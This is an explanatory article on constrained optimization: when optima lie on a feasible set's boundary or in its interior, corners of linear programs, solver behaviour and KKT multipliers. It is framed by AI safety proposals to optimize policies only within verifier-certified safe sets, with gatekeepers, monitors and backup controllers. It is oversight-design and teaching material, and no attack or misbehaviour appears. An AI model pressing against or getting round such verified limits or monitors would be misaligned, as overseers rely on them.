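# When constrained optima lie on the boundary of the feasible set and when in its interior

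## What does it mean to optimize inside a verified safe set?

Constrained optimization means finding the best choice that a set of limits permits. That choice may lie at the edge of what the limits allow, or further in, with room to spare on every side. Which of these happens now matters in practice for AI safety, because some researchers propose letting an AI system pursue high performance only among behaviours that a separate program, called a verifier, has certified as safe.

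### Objectives, limits and the shape they make

An optimization problem starts with variables, the numbers that the optimizer may set. The objective f(x) gives each choice x a score, which can be pictured as the height of a landscape above a map of the choices. Each limit has the form g_i(x) ≤ b_i, where g_i(x) measures how much of something the choice uses and b_i is the amount allowed. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, write limits the same way but minimize the objective instead of maximizing it, which is equivalent because maximizing f is the same as minimizing −f.

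The feasible set consists of all choices that satisfy every limit. Suppose a controller sets the outputs x and y of two pumps that feed one pipe, and the limits are x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, x ≤ 7, y ≤ 8 and x + y ≤ 10. (In standard form, the first two are −x ≤ 0 and −y ≤ 0.) The first four limits allow a rectangle 7 wide and 8 high. The fifth cuts a triangle off the rectangle's upper right corner, because both pumps at full output would deliver 15 units into a pipe that takes 10. This leaves a five-sided figure with corners at (0,0), (7,0), (7,3), (2,8) and (0,8). A corner, or vertex, is a feasible point that does not lie between any two other feasible points.

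The slack of a limit, b_i − g_i(x), is the room left before the choice x reaches it. A limit is active when its slack is zero. A feasible point is in the interior if every sufficiently small move from it stays feasible, and on the boundary otherwise. The setting (3,4), for instance, is in the interior because the controller can move about 2.1 units in any direction before it reaches a limit.

| Setting (x, y) | Slack in x ≤ 7 | Slack in y ≤ 8 | Slack in x + y ≤ 10 | Position |
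|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 4 | 4 | 3 | interior |
| (6, 4) | 1 | 4 | 0 | boundary, on the sloping edge |
| (7, 3) | 0 | 5 | 0 | boundary, at a corner |
| (7, 8) | 0 | 0 | −5 | not feasible |

In this example, a feasible point is on the boundary exactly when at least one limit is active. This is usually true, but not always. For instance, the limit −(x − 3)² ≤ 0 is active at x = 3 but excludes no points, so it doesn't put x = 3 on the boundary.

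The gradient of f at a point lists the slope of f in each variable, and it points in the direction in which f increases fastest. For f = 2x + y, the gradient is (2, 1) everywhere. A set is convex if the straight line segment between any two of its points stays in the set. Formally, whenever the set contains u and v, it also contains αu + (1 − α)v for every α between 0 and 1 (Bertsekas, 2010). The five-sided figure is convex, but a horseshoe is not. A function is convex, like a bowl, if the line segment between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph, and concave, like a dome, if the segment never goes above it. A linear function is both, because the segment lies on the graph.

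A best choice may not exist. *Optimization Problems*, a textbook appendix, gives the example of minimizing 1/x over the positive numbers, where the optimal value is 0 but no x attains it. In the two-machine example, any continuous objective has a best setting because the feasible set is bounded and includes its boundary. If the last limit were the strict inequality x + y < 10, a controller rewarded for total output could keep getting closer to 10 without ever reaching a best setting.

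### Where the limits come from

The constraints on an AI system acting in the world need a justification, unlike those in a textbook exercise, which are simply given. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general framework for justifying them, with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee, ideally a checkable proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

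For the two machines, the world model might be a set of equations linking their outputs to the pressure in the shared pipe, and the specification might be that the pressure never exceeds the pipe's rating. The verifier would prove that every setting within the five limits meets this specification, without having to test settings one at a time. This is its main advantage over ordinary testing, which can find failures but can't show that none remain.

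The formal version covers whole policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Dalrymple and colleagues let the specification assign each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier calculates or estimates that number, and the policy counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in some permissible set. Suppose the number is the probability that no harm occurs, and the permissible results are those that guarantee at least 0.999. If the verifier shows that a policy's probability is between 0.9994 and 1, the policy passes with slack of 0.0004. The policies that pass form the verified safe set, a feasible set whose members a verifier has certified as meeting a safety specification, relative to a model of the world. This set need not have as simple a shape as the five-sided figure.

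How strong a guarantee the certificate gives depends on the kind of verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check, and they hold that strong guarantees require level 8 or above. At level 9, the verifier supplies a sound bound, so the true probability of failure is never higher than the verifier's figure but may be lower. A sound verifier can therefore reject acceptable policies, and the verified safe set may be smaller than the set of policies that meet the specification. A policy at the edge of the verified set can then have some margin that the verifier does not detect.

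A set is verified as safe only relative to a model. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 conference participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe formal verification as a complete guarantee given specified assumptions. They also judged that the methods of 2025 could not yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. For those systems, a verified safe set is still more a design goal than something an optimizer can be placed in. Verified safe sets are closer to routine for narrower systems. Dalrymple and colleagues point to existing work guaranteeing that a controller keeps a robot or a drone within a safe region.

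### From a certificate to an optimization problem

Certification alone does not maximize anything. *Optimization Problems* calls the search for any point that satisfies the limits a feasibility problem, which is equivalent to an optimization problem whose objective is the constant 0. A controller that leaves both machines switched off, at (0,0), solves this problem but is useless.

The demand for performance is explicit in the programme that has done most to fund this line of work. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research, launched it on the basis of a thesis by David Dalrymple, one of the two lead authors of the framework paper. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper", a targeted AI system that would keep an autonomous agent within agreed specifications. One of the programme's machine-learning objectives, "policy training",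 was to develop methods for training policies that carry safety guarantees over a finite period and also achieve high performance in typical situations. Write J(π) for the performance of a policy π, g(π) for the verifier's upper bound on its probability of causing harm, and b for the probability that society is prepared to tolerate. The task is then to

maximize J(π) subject to g(π) ≤ b,

which is a constrained optimization problem of the same form as the one with two machines. Dalrymple did not put it in this notation, but a demand for high performance among certified policies hardly admits another reading. The economics pushed the same way. The thesis was meant to answer the objection that certified systems could not compete, and it set the goal of a learned controller that would beat uncertified ones on both performance and resilience.

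The training methods that Dalrymple listed might keep an optimizer inside the set in practice. With probabilistic shielding, training excludes actions that the verifier would reject, so the search stays within the limits from the start. Another method adds the verifier's counterexamples, the specific cases in which a policy fails, to the training data. A third runs a fast verifier while the system operates. If verification of the high-performance policy fails, control should pass to a backup policy that gives up some performance for guarantees that cover more kinds of situations.

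ARIA has since dropped this part of the plan. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the capabilities the machine-learning team was supposed to develop would probably arrive without it. ARIA stopped selecting that team shortly before applications closed. Nora Ammann, who took over as programme director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It moved the £18 million earmarked for machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity the first field of application. ARIA also changed the plan because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper approach had come to look less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

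ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million, ranging from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. It also confirms that the planned second round of projects, on physical systems such as energy grids, will not go ahead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for further proposals is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties, under clearly stated threat models and assumptions.

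Most of this newer work concerns feasibility. A proof that software never leaks a key shows that the software belongs to an acceptable set, and there may be no score left to maximize. Constrained optimization is still relevant, though, since Ammann lists energy dispatch and supply chains among possible later applications. Ammann also describes systems made of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, certified together against specifications for safety, robustness and performance. Performance here appears as another requirement to meet rather than a quantity to maximize. Dalrymple and colleagues had already required specifications to be bounded, so that a system could satisfy them completely.

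### Whether the edge is any less safe

If the verified set is truly safe, an optimizer operating at a safety limit is not doing anything dangerous. Suppose the pipe really does withstand any combined output up to 10, and the specification covers everything that anyone cares about. Then the corner (7,3) is exactly as safe as (3,4), and moving the controller inwards would reduce output without improving safety.

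Some specifications limit a probability. Ammann's example is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would have happened had the system done nothing. A policy for which that limit is active may use all of the allowed risk, while a policy with slack is certain to use less, so the first is riskier even if the model and the proof are perfect. It still meets the standard people chose when they set the limit, and if they dislike policies at the edge, the sensible remedy is to lower the limit.

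Apart from that, the optimum's location matters only where the world model, the specification or the implementation may be wrong. The world model may overestimate what the pipe can take. The specification may leave out a harm nobody thought to write down, such as noise or slow wear. The implementation may differ from the design, for example because a sensor reads low. A flawless proof shows only that the system meets its specification, which Song and colleagues call verification. They separate this from validation, which means checking whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs.

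The possibility of error does not by itself favour the interior. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved to satisfy its specification over n steps should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, this is about 0.90. This bound is the same for controllers at (7,3) and (3,4), because the calculation treats the model at each step as either right or wrong. Position matters once the model can be slightly wrong. For example, a pipe that can actually withstand only 9.8 units would fail under the controller at (7,3) but hold under the one at (3,4).

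## Why does a linear objective end at a corner?

A linear program has a linear objective and finitely many linear limits, like those of the two machines. Its objective, c·p, multiplies each number in the choice p by a fixed coefficient and adds the results. Suppose a unit of output earns 3 from the first machine and 2 from the second. Then c = (3, 2), and the controller maximizes 3x + 2y.

### Why no interior point is best

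The gradient of a linear objective is the same vector c everywhere, so the direction of improvement never changes. If p is an interior point, then every move from p shorter than some distance r stays feasible. A move of length t < r in the direction of c raises the objective by t|c|, where |c| is the length of c. Unless c is zero, that gain is positive, so p isn't optimal.

At (3, 4), for example, the machines earn 17. If the controller moves 2 units in the direction (3, 2), it reaches about (4.66, 5.11), which is still feasible, and the machines earn about 24.2. It can continue in the same direction until it meets the limit x + y ≤ 10 at (4.8, 5.2), where the machines earn 24.8.

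This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the limits, so it also holds for curved limits and nonconvex sets. It shows only that the optimum, if there is one, lies somewhere on the boundary. The point (4.8, 5.2) is on the boundary, but the controller can still do better by moving along the sloping edge, because each unit it shifts from the second machine to the first adds 3 and subtracts 2. It can keep improving until it reaches (7,3), where the limit x ≤ 7 stops it.

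### How many limits are active at a corner

Two limits are active at (7,3) in the plane, and in general a corner in n dimensions has at least n active limits. Each linear limit can be written as a·p ≤ b, where a is its list of coefficients. If some nonzero direction d satisfies a·d = 0 for every limit active at p, then a short enough move from p along d, or the opposite way, keeps those limits active without violating the others. So p lies midway between two feasible points and is not a corner. Such a d always exists when fewer than n limits are active, because fewer than n equations of the form a·d = 0 always have a nonzero solution in n dimensions.

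More precisely, a corner needs n active limits that are linearly independent, meaning that no limit's coefficient list is a combination of the others. Writing x ≤ 7 a second time as 2x ≤ 14 makes two limits active along the whole right-hand edge, but it creates no new corners. The textbook chapter *LP Formulation and Geometry* also proves the converse, that a feasible point p with n linearly independent active limits is a corner. Suppose p lies between feasible points u and v. The limits active at p must also be active at u and v, because an average of two numbers that are at most b can equal b only if both numbers equal b. But n independent equations in n unknowns have only one solution, so u and v both equal p.

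A corner can have more than n active limits. Adding the limit 2x + y ≤ 17 to the example would not change the feasible set, since this limit follows from x ≤ 7 and x + y ≤ 10, but three limits would then be active at (7,3).

In a plan with 1,000 variables, then, every corner has at least 1,000 active limits, counting limits such as x ≥ 0. If all the variables must be nonnegative and there are only 50 other limits, at most 50 of the 1,000 independent active limits can come from those others. The rest are nonnegativity limits, so at least 950 variables are zero, and the plan leaves out the activities they represent.

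### The fundamental theorem

The fundamental theorem of linear programming states that if a linear program has an optimum and its feasible set has at least one corner, then some corner is optimal. The proof generalizes the argument about sliding along the edge.

If an optimum p is not a corner, the controller can move both ways along some direction d while every active limit stays active. The objective must be constant along d, because otherwise it would rise one way and a short move that way would beat p. A feasible set with corners contains no complete straight line, so in at least one of the two directions the controller reaches a limit that was not active before. This limit is linearly independent of the old ones, because a·d, where a is a limit's coefficient vector, is zero for every old limit and nonzero for the new one. Each such move adds at least one independent active limit, so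 after at most n moves the controller is at a corner with the same objective value as p.

Since each corner is the meeting point of n independent limits, the number of corners is finite. In the example, there are 10 ways to pick two of the five limits. Two of these pairs have parallel boundary lines, which never meet. Three pairs meet outside the feasible set, at (0,10), (10,0) and (7,8). The remaining five give the corners, and the controller needs to compare only those:

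| Corner | Active limits | 3x + 2y | 3x + 3y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (7, 0) | x ≤ 7, y ≥ 0 | 21 | 21 |
| (7, 3) | x ≤ 7, x + y ≤ 10 | **27** | **30** |
| (2, 8) | y ≤ 8, x + y ≤ 10 | 22 | **30** |
| (0, 8) | x ≥ 0, y ≤ 8 | 16 | 24 |

The objective 3x + 2y reaches its best value, 27, at (7,3). For each t, the points with 3x + 2y = t form a straight line, and raising t slides this line across the figure. The line 3x + 2y = 27 is the last one to touch the figure.

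Both of the theorem's conditions matter. Suppose the only limits are x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. This set has a corner at (0,0), but 3x + 2y can grow without limit, so there is no optimum. An unbounded set can still have an optimum for a different objective. If running the machines only cost money, and the objective were −3x − 2y, the best choice in the same set would be (0,0).

Now suppose that x + y ≤ 10 is the only limit, so outputs can be negative. The feasible set is then a half-plane, which has no corners. The objective 3x + 3y still has a maximum of 30, which it reaches at every point on the line x + y = 10. *LP Formulation and Geometry* proves that a nonempty set defined by linear limits has a corner exactly when it contains no complete line. Most practical linear programs meet this condition because they require every variable to be nonnegative, which rules out complete lines.

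### Ties

If both machines earn 3 per unit, the objective is 3x + 3y, and the corners (2,8) and (7,3) tie at 30. Every point on the edge between them also earns 30, because x + y = 10 along it. The direction of improvement, (3, 3), is perpendicular to this edge, so moving along the edge doesn't change the objective. In more dimensions, a whole face of the feasible set can tie. A linear program never has exactly two optima, because every point on the segment between two optima is also optimal.

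The five-sided figure has five edges, so only five directions of the objective produce a tie, and a randomly chosen direction has probability zero of being one of them. A small change in earnings breaks the tie. At 3x + 2.99y the only optimum is (7,3), and at 3x + 3.01y it is (2,8). A change of less than 1% in one coefficient moves x from 7 to 2 and y from 3 to 8 but barely changes the best value.

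Although ties are exceptional among all possible objectives, they are common among those that people write down, so the choice of algorithm matters. Real objectives are not random. Identical machines, for example, earn identical amounts, and many variables in a large model may have no direct effect on the objective. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *From an Interior Point to a Corner Point* that large sets of tied optima are usual in real applications.

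### How solvers choose among tied optima

The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, moves from corner to corner along edges that improve the objective. To maximise 3x + 2y, it could start at (0,0), move to (7,0) and then to (7,3). It stops there because the objective is 27 at (7,3) but 21 and 22 at the neighbouring corners. Checking the neighbours is enough because the feasible set is convex. Every feasible move away from (7,3) is a combination of moves along its two edges, and moving along either edge lowers the objective.

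With 3x + 3y, which corner the method returns depends on which variable it increases first. If it increases x first, it goes through (7,0) and stops at (7,3). If it increases y first, it goes through (0,8) and stops at (2,8).

(How long such a walk can get is a separate question, which had been open for decades. OpenAI released a proof on 24 November 2026 that the shortest route between two corners can be longer than any polynomial in the numbers of variables and limits, as Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recounts. A simplex method that visits only exact corners therefore can't be fast on every problem. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, expects little practical effect, partly because real implementations slightly perturb the limits or the objective, and partly because the known counterexamples have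 an absurdly large number of dimensions.)

Interior-point methods work differently. They add a term to the objective that penalizes small slack, and then gradually weaken it. For the two machines, the modified objective is

3x + 2y + μ[ln x + ln y + ln(7 − x) + ln(8 − y) + ln(10 − x − y)],

where μ is a positive number and each logarithm contains the slack of one limit. As any slack approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so the best point of the modified problem is always in the interior. With μ = 1 it is about (6.08, 3.43), which earns 25.1. With μ = 0.1 it is about (6.90, 3.05), which earns 26.8. As μ shrinks to zero, these points trace a curve, the central path, that ends at (7,3). Stopping early would leave the controller in the interior, but only because it had not finished maximizing 3x + 2y.

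When optima tie, the central path ends in the middle of them. Catteau, Glancy and colleagues (2025), in *Central Path Art*, give a proof of this known result, in a paper that uses such paths to draw flowers and tilings. The endpoint is the analytic centre of the optimal face, which is the tied point with the largest product of slacks, leaving out the limits that are active at every tied optimum. On the edge from (2,8) to (7,3), y equals 10 − x, so the product is

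x(10 − x)(7 − x)(x − 2).

It is largest at x ≈ 4.60, so the method tends to (4.60, 5.40). The objective is 30 there, as it is at the two corners, but the point leaves a slack of 2.4 in x ≤ 7 and 2.6 in y ≤ 8. That slack is useful if those two limits might be slightly wrong. But x + y ≤ 10 has no slack at any of the tied optima, so the analytic centre is still on the boundary of the whole feasible set.

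The analytic centre depends on how the limits are written as well as on the set they define, and Catteau and colleagues note that the same is true of the central path. If the verifier's output listed x ≤ 7 twice, the factor 7 − x would appear twice in the product, and the method would tend to about (3.85, 6.15) instead, even though the feasible set and the objective would be unchanged.

Users of interior-point methods often get a corner anyway, because solvers commonly finish with a step called crossover. This step pushes variables one at a time towards their limits until it reaches a corner, much as in the proof of the fundamental theorem. From (4.60, 5.40), crossover would move to one end of the edge. The documentation of HiGHS, an open-source solver, describes crossover as the default for its interior-point methods, and Gurobi, a commercial solver, also runs it by default. Users can switch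 it off in both.

*Concurrent Crossover for PDHG* (2025) lists several advantages of corner solutions. The simplex method can quickly update a corner solution after a small change to the model. Corner solutions also set most variables to one of their bounds, and a short list of variables is enough to record one exactly. These advantages are computational and don't make a corner a better plan than any other optimal solution.

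A newer algorithm, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), has no built-in tendency to end at the centre or at a corner. It has become popular because it runs well on graphics processors. Rothberg (2025), in *Backing PDHG into a Corner*, tried to steer it towards corners on 63 large models, chosen because they seemed to have large sets of tied optima. After PDHG found an approximate optimum, Rothberg restricted the problem to the tied solutions and replaced the objective with a random one, which is very likely to have a unique best point at a corner. Ge and colleagues had earlier used this technique with interior-point methods.

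The steering finished within an hour on 54 of the models. On those, it cut the number of pushes that crossover needed to about 0.5% of the original number, on average, and crossover time to 12%. But it also took about four times as many PDHG iterations as solving the original problem, and total running time fell for only about 20% of the models. Reaching a corner can thus take a lot of computation even after the optimum value has been found, and there is no reason to do it when only the value is needed.

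Someone who needs a particular one of several tied optima should therefore specify it, for instance by adding a second objective that favours slack. Otherwise the solver may return a different optimum for reasons unrelated to the problem. In the MathWorks forum thread *Does function linprog by interior point method have crossover process*, a user found that two interior-point algorithms gave different answers when optima tied. The reply was that no implementation can guarantee the same optimum across computers or software versions.

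### Round feasible sets

Suppose the verifier had certified only a disc of radius 2 around (3,4), which fits inside the five-sided figure. The objective 3x + 2y still has its optimum on the boundary, at about (4.66, 5.11), which is 2 units from the centre in the direction (3, 2). Every boundary point of a disc is a corner by definition, because none lies between two other feasible points. But only one limit is active at this optimum, even though the disc is two-dimensional. The rule that a corner in n dimensions has at least n active limits applies to sets with straight sides.

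A disc has no flat edges either, so a nonzero linear objective never produces a tie. The only optimum of 3x + 3y is about (4.41, 5.41). Small changes in the objective also move the optimum only slightly. Going from 3x + 2.99y to 3x + 3.01y moves it less than 0.01 units around the circle, whereas in the five-sided figure the same change moves it about 7 units, from one corner to another.

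## How do the KKT conditions show which limits an optimum presses against?

The corner rule needs a linear objective, but the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions also cover curved objectives and curved limits, provided their gradients vary continuously. They identify the limits that hold an optimum in place. Kuhn and Tucker published the conditions in *Nonlinear Programming* in 1951. William Karush had proved the same result in a 1939 master's thesis, as Cottle (2012) notes, and the name has included Karush since about the 1970s.

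### Balancing the gradient

The normal of each limit g_i(x) ≤ b_i is the gradient ∇g_i. Where the limit is active, the normal points straight out of the region the limit allows. The normal of x + y ≤ 10 is (1, 1), that of x ≤ 7 is (1, 0), and that of y ≥ 0, which is −y ≤ 0 in standard form, is (0, −1).

Suppose p is an optimum. A short move from p in a direction d raises the objective if ∇f·d > 0. To a first approximation, the move stays feasible if ∇g_i·d ≤ 0 for every active limit, since a short enough move can't reach the others. Apart from some awkward sets described below, no direction can satisfy both conditions, because p would then not be an optimum.

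Kuhn and Tucker's proof then uses Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities. By the lemma, if no feasible direction improves f, ∇f must be a sum of the active normals, each multiplied by a number that is zero or positive. All such sums form a cone. If ∇f lay outside the cone, a plane through the cone's tip would separate the two, and the direction perpendicular to this plane, on the side of ∇f, would be a feasible improvement.

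At (7,3) the active normals are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the cone contains every direction from 0° to 45° above the x-axis. The gradient of 3x + 2y points at about 34°, which is inside, and it splits into

(3, 2) = 2·(1, 1) + 1·(1, 0).

The numbers 2 and 1 are the multipliers of x + y ≤ 10 and x ≤ 7. In general, the KKT conditions require a multiplier λ_i for each limit such that:

- ∇f(p) = Σ λ_i ∇g_i(p) (stationarity)
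- g_i(p) ≤ b_i for every limit (feasibility)
- λ_i ≥ 0 for every limit (nonnegativity)
- λ_i(b_i − g_i(p)) = 0 for every limit (complementary slackness)

Complementary slackness means that a limit's multiplier and its slack can't both be positive, so only active limits help to balance the gradient. For the objective 3x + 2y, leaving out any one of the four conditions would let in a wrong answer:

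| Setting | Multipliers that balance (3, 2) | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 3) | 2 on x + y ≤ 10, 1 on x ≤ 7 | none |
| (4.8, 5.2) | none, since only x + y ≤ 10 is active | stationarity |
| (7, 8) | 3 on x ≤ 7, 2 on y ≤ 8 | feasibility |
| (2, 8) | 3 on x + y ≤ 10, −1 on y ≤ 8 | nonnegativity |
| (3, 4) | 2 on x + y ≤ 10, 1 on x ≤ 7 | complementary slackness |

At (2,8), the negative multiplier on y ≤ 8 means that the controller can earn 1 more for every unit by which it lowers y while keeping the total at 10. At (3,4), the multipliers have the right signs, but they belong to limits that the controller hasn't reached, so those limits can't stop it from moving.

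### When the conditions prove that a point is best

The multipliers at (7,3) also give a short proof of optimality. Every feasible setting satisfies x + y ≤ 10 and x ≤ 7. Doubling the first inequality and adding the second gives

3x + 2y ≤ 10·2 + 7·1 = 27.

No feasible setting can earn more than 27, and (7,3) earns exactly 27. In *Linear Programming*, Border (2020) states the general rule that a feasible choice and a set of multipliers are both optimal when the value of the choice equals the bound the multipliers give. Anyone can check this without repeating the search, so an optimizer that reports its multipliers along with its choice makes it easy to confirm that the choice is the best one, though the check doesn't show whether the limits are safe.

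The same reasoning works whenever f is concave and every g_i is convex. If p satisfies the KKT conditions and x is any other feasible choice, then

f(x) ≤ f(p) + ∇f(p)·(x − p)
= f(p) + Σ λ_i ∇g_i(p)·(x − p)
≤ f(p) + Σ λ_i [g_i(x) − g_i(p)]
≤ f(p).

The first line holds because a concave function never rises above its tangents, and the second follows from stationarity. The third holds because a convex function never falls below its tangents and no multiplier is negative. The last step holds because any limit with a positive multiplier is active at p, so g_i(p) = b_i, and g_i(x) can't exceed b_i.

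Without concavity, the KKT conditions can hold at points that are far from best. An example is maximizing the bowl-shaped objective (x − 3)² + (y − 4)², which increases with distance from (3,4). Seven points in the five-sided figure satisfy the conditions: the bowl's bottom at (3,4), the edge points (3,0), (0,4) and (4.5, 5.5), and the corners (0,0), (7,0) and (0,8). The best is (7,0), where the objective is 32, and the worst is (3,4), where it is 0.

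Second derivatives can eliminate some of these candidates. The textbook chapter *Theory of Constrained Optimization* describes them as tie-breakers for directions in which the gradient doesn't determine whether the objective rises or falls. At (4.5, 5.5) the gradient is perpendicular to the sloping edge, so the edge is one of these directions. The objective curves upwards along it, so the controller gains by moving either way. The same check eliminates (3,0), (0,4) and (3,4). The three corners remain, and each is better than all feasible points near it. To choose among them, the controller has to compare the objective's values there.

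### When an optimum can fail the conditions

The derivation assumed that the normals describe the feasible set accurately near p. Kuhn and Tucker gave an example in which they don't. The limits are x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and y ≤ (1 − x)³, and the objective is to maximize x. The feasible set narrows to a cusp at (1, 0), which is the optimum. The gradient there is (1, 0), but the active normals are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and no combination of those gives (1, 0).

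*Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions* (Farina, 2025) traces the failure to the straight-line approximation of the curved limit at that point, y ≤ 0. Together with y ≥ 0, this allows a move to the right along the x-axis, although no feasible point lies in that direction.

The failure comes from how the set is described. Adding the redundant limit x ≤ 1 leaves the set unchanged, but the limit's normal is (1, 0), so a multiplier of 1 on it balances the gradient and the KKT conditions now hold at the same optimum.

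A constraint qualification is an assumption that rules out such failures. Farina lists several, and any one of them is enough:

- The active limits are all linear.
- The normals of the active limits are linearly independent.
- The limits are convex, and some feasible choice leaves slack in all of them (Slater's condition).

The two-machine example qualifies because its limits are linear. Slater's condition would suit a verified safe set with convex limits, since a verifier would only need to certify one choice that lies strictly within every limit. When Slater's condition holds for such a set and the objective is concave, a choice is optimal if and only if it satisfies the KKT conditions.

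### What the conditions imply about the interior

If every limit has slack at an optimum, complementary slackness makes all the multipliers zero, and stationarity reduces to ∇f = 0. An interior optimum is therefore a stationary point of the objective, and the limits do not determine its position. *Lagrange Multipliers*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, gives the geometric reason: the only outward normal at an interior point is the zero vector. A limit can also be active without excluding any points, as −(x − 3)² ≤ 0 is at x = 3, but its gradient there is zero, so it adds nothing to the stationarity condition.

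So if ∇f is zero nowhere in the feasible set, any optimum is on the boundary. This covers every nonconstant linear objective and many curved ones. Suppose wear reduces the machines' earnings to 3x + 2y − 0.1x² − 0.1y². The gradient is (3 − 0.2x, 2 − 0.2y), which is zero only at (15,10), outside the limits. The best setting is still (7,3), but the multipliers fall to 1.4 on x + y ≤ 10 and 0.2 on x ≤ 7.

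Conversely, a stationary point inside the set is optimal if f is concave, but otherwise it may be the worst point available, as in the bowl example. The next section covers which objectives have interior peaks.

### A peak outside the limits

Suppose the controller is set to bring outputs as close as possible to x = 9 and y = 6, so it maximizes −(x − 9)² − (y − 6)². This objective is concave with a single peak at (9, 6), which violates two of the limits. Its gradient is (18 − 2x, 12 − 2y).

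One way to solve such a problem is to guess which limits are active, solve the resulting equations, and check the remaining conditions. If no limit is active, the answer is (9,6), which isn't feasible. If only x ≤ 7 is active, then x = 7 and y = 6, for a total of 13, which is too much for the pipe. If x ≤ 7 and x + y ≤ 10 are both active, the controller is at the corner (7,3). The gradient there is

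(4, 6) = 6·(1, 1) − 2·(1, 0),

and the multiplier of −2 shows that the controller should move away from x ≤ 7.

The guess that only x + y ≤ 10 is active works. Stationarity then requires 18 − 2x = 12 − 2y = λ, so x = y + 3. Since the outputs add up to 10, the solution is (6.5, 3.5), with λ = 5. The slack is 0.5 in x ≤ 7 and 4.5 in y ≤ 8. Because the objective is concave and the limits are linear, no other guesses need testing.

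This optimum lies on an edge rather than at a corner. Settings with equal objective values lie on circles around the peak, (9,6), and the smallest circle that reaches the feasible set touches it at (6.5, 3.5). The objective is −12.5 there and −13 at the best corner, (7,3), so a controller that compared only corners would miss the optimum.

Guessing which limits are active becomes impractical when there are many, since even five limits have 32 subsets, but sometimes the conditions give the active limits directly. *Lagrange Multipliers and KKT* (2026), a lecture from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), shows how to find the nonnegative numbers that add up to 1 and are closest to given targets. Stationarity and complementary slackness together require subtracting the same amount from every target and replacing any negative result with zero. For targets of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1,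 the amount is 0.15 and the answer is 0.65, 0.35 and 0. Only the third number's nonnegativity limit is active. The same method works for thousands of numbers.

### Multipliers as prices

A multiplier also measures how fast the best possible earnings rise as its limit loosens. If the pipe's limit rises from 10 to 10.5, the best setting for 3x + 2y moves from (7, 3) to (7, 3.5), and earnings rise from 27 to 28. A gain of 1 from half a unit is a rate of 2, which equals the pipe's multiplier. If the limit on the first machine rises from 7 to 7.5 instead, the best setting is (7.5, 2.5), which earns 27.5, so the rate is 1. Economists call these rates shadow prices, and Kuhn and Tucker already interpreted their multipliers as prices of scarce resources.

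For the target at (9,6), the multiplier of 5 predicts a gain of 2.5 from the same change in the pipe's limit. The best setting moves to (6.75, 3.75) and the objective rises from −12.5 to −10.125, a gain of only 2.375, because the multiplier falls as the limit loosens. It falls to 4 when the limit reaches 11 and to 0 at 13, where the best setting is (7,6) and only x ≤ 7 still keeps it from the target.

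In concave problems with convex limits, a multiplier never understates the gain from loosening a limit. If v(b) is the best value when the limits are b_1, b_2 and so on, Boyd and Vandenberghe show, in the equivalent terms of minimization, that

v(b + u) ≤ v(b) + Σ λ_i u_i

for changes u_i of any size. When u_i is negative, the same inequality shows that tightening the limit costs at least as much as the multiplier predicts. Tightening the pipe's limit from 10 to 9.5, for example, costs 2.625 in the target problem, against a predicted 2.5.

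If v is differentiable at b, the multiplier equals the exact rate at which v changes. This can fail in two ways, one of which is that no multiplier exists. In a variant of an example from TTIC, we maximize x subject only to x² ≤ 0, so x must be 0. Loosening the limit to x² ≤ u raises the best value to √u, which has an infinite rate of increase at u = 0, so no finite multiplier can match it.

The more common failure is that several sets of multipliers are valid at once. Suppose the verifier's output includes the redundant limit 2x + y ≤ 17, which makes three limits active at (7, 3). The multiplier of x + y ≤ 10 can now be anything from 1 to 2, with the other two adjusting to match. If the pipe's limit rises from 10 to 10.5, the best setting becomes (6.5, 4) and earnings rise by 0.5, a rate of 1. If it falls to 9.5, the best setting becomes (7, 2.5) and earnings fall by 1, a rate of 2. *Computing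 True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming* (Ho, 2000) gives the general rule for linear programs that the smallest valid multiplier is the rate of change when a limit is loosened, and the largest is the rate when it is tightened.

Solvers usually report only one set of multipliers. In Ho's example, which minimizes a cost subject to three minimum requirements, the commercial solver LINDO reported a price of 0 for one requirement, but raising that requirement by 0.1 increased the cost by 1.8. A user can detect the problem from the solver's sensitivity analysis, which lists how far each limit can move before the solver's current description of the optimum stops applying. Ho shows that the reported price is right for any direction in which this range is greater than zero, but in the LINDO example the range was zero in both directions.

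For objectives that aren't concave, a limit's multiplier is a reliable measure of the gain from relaxing that limit only when the change is small. *Theory of Constrained Optimization* derives this measure by assuming that the same limits stay active and the multipliers barely change. A larger change may also make a distant feasible point the new optimum, and the old multipliers give no information about that point.

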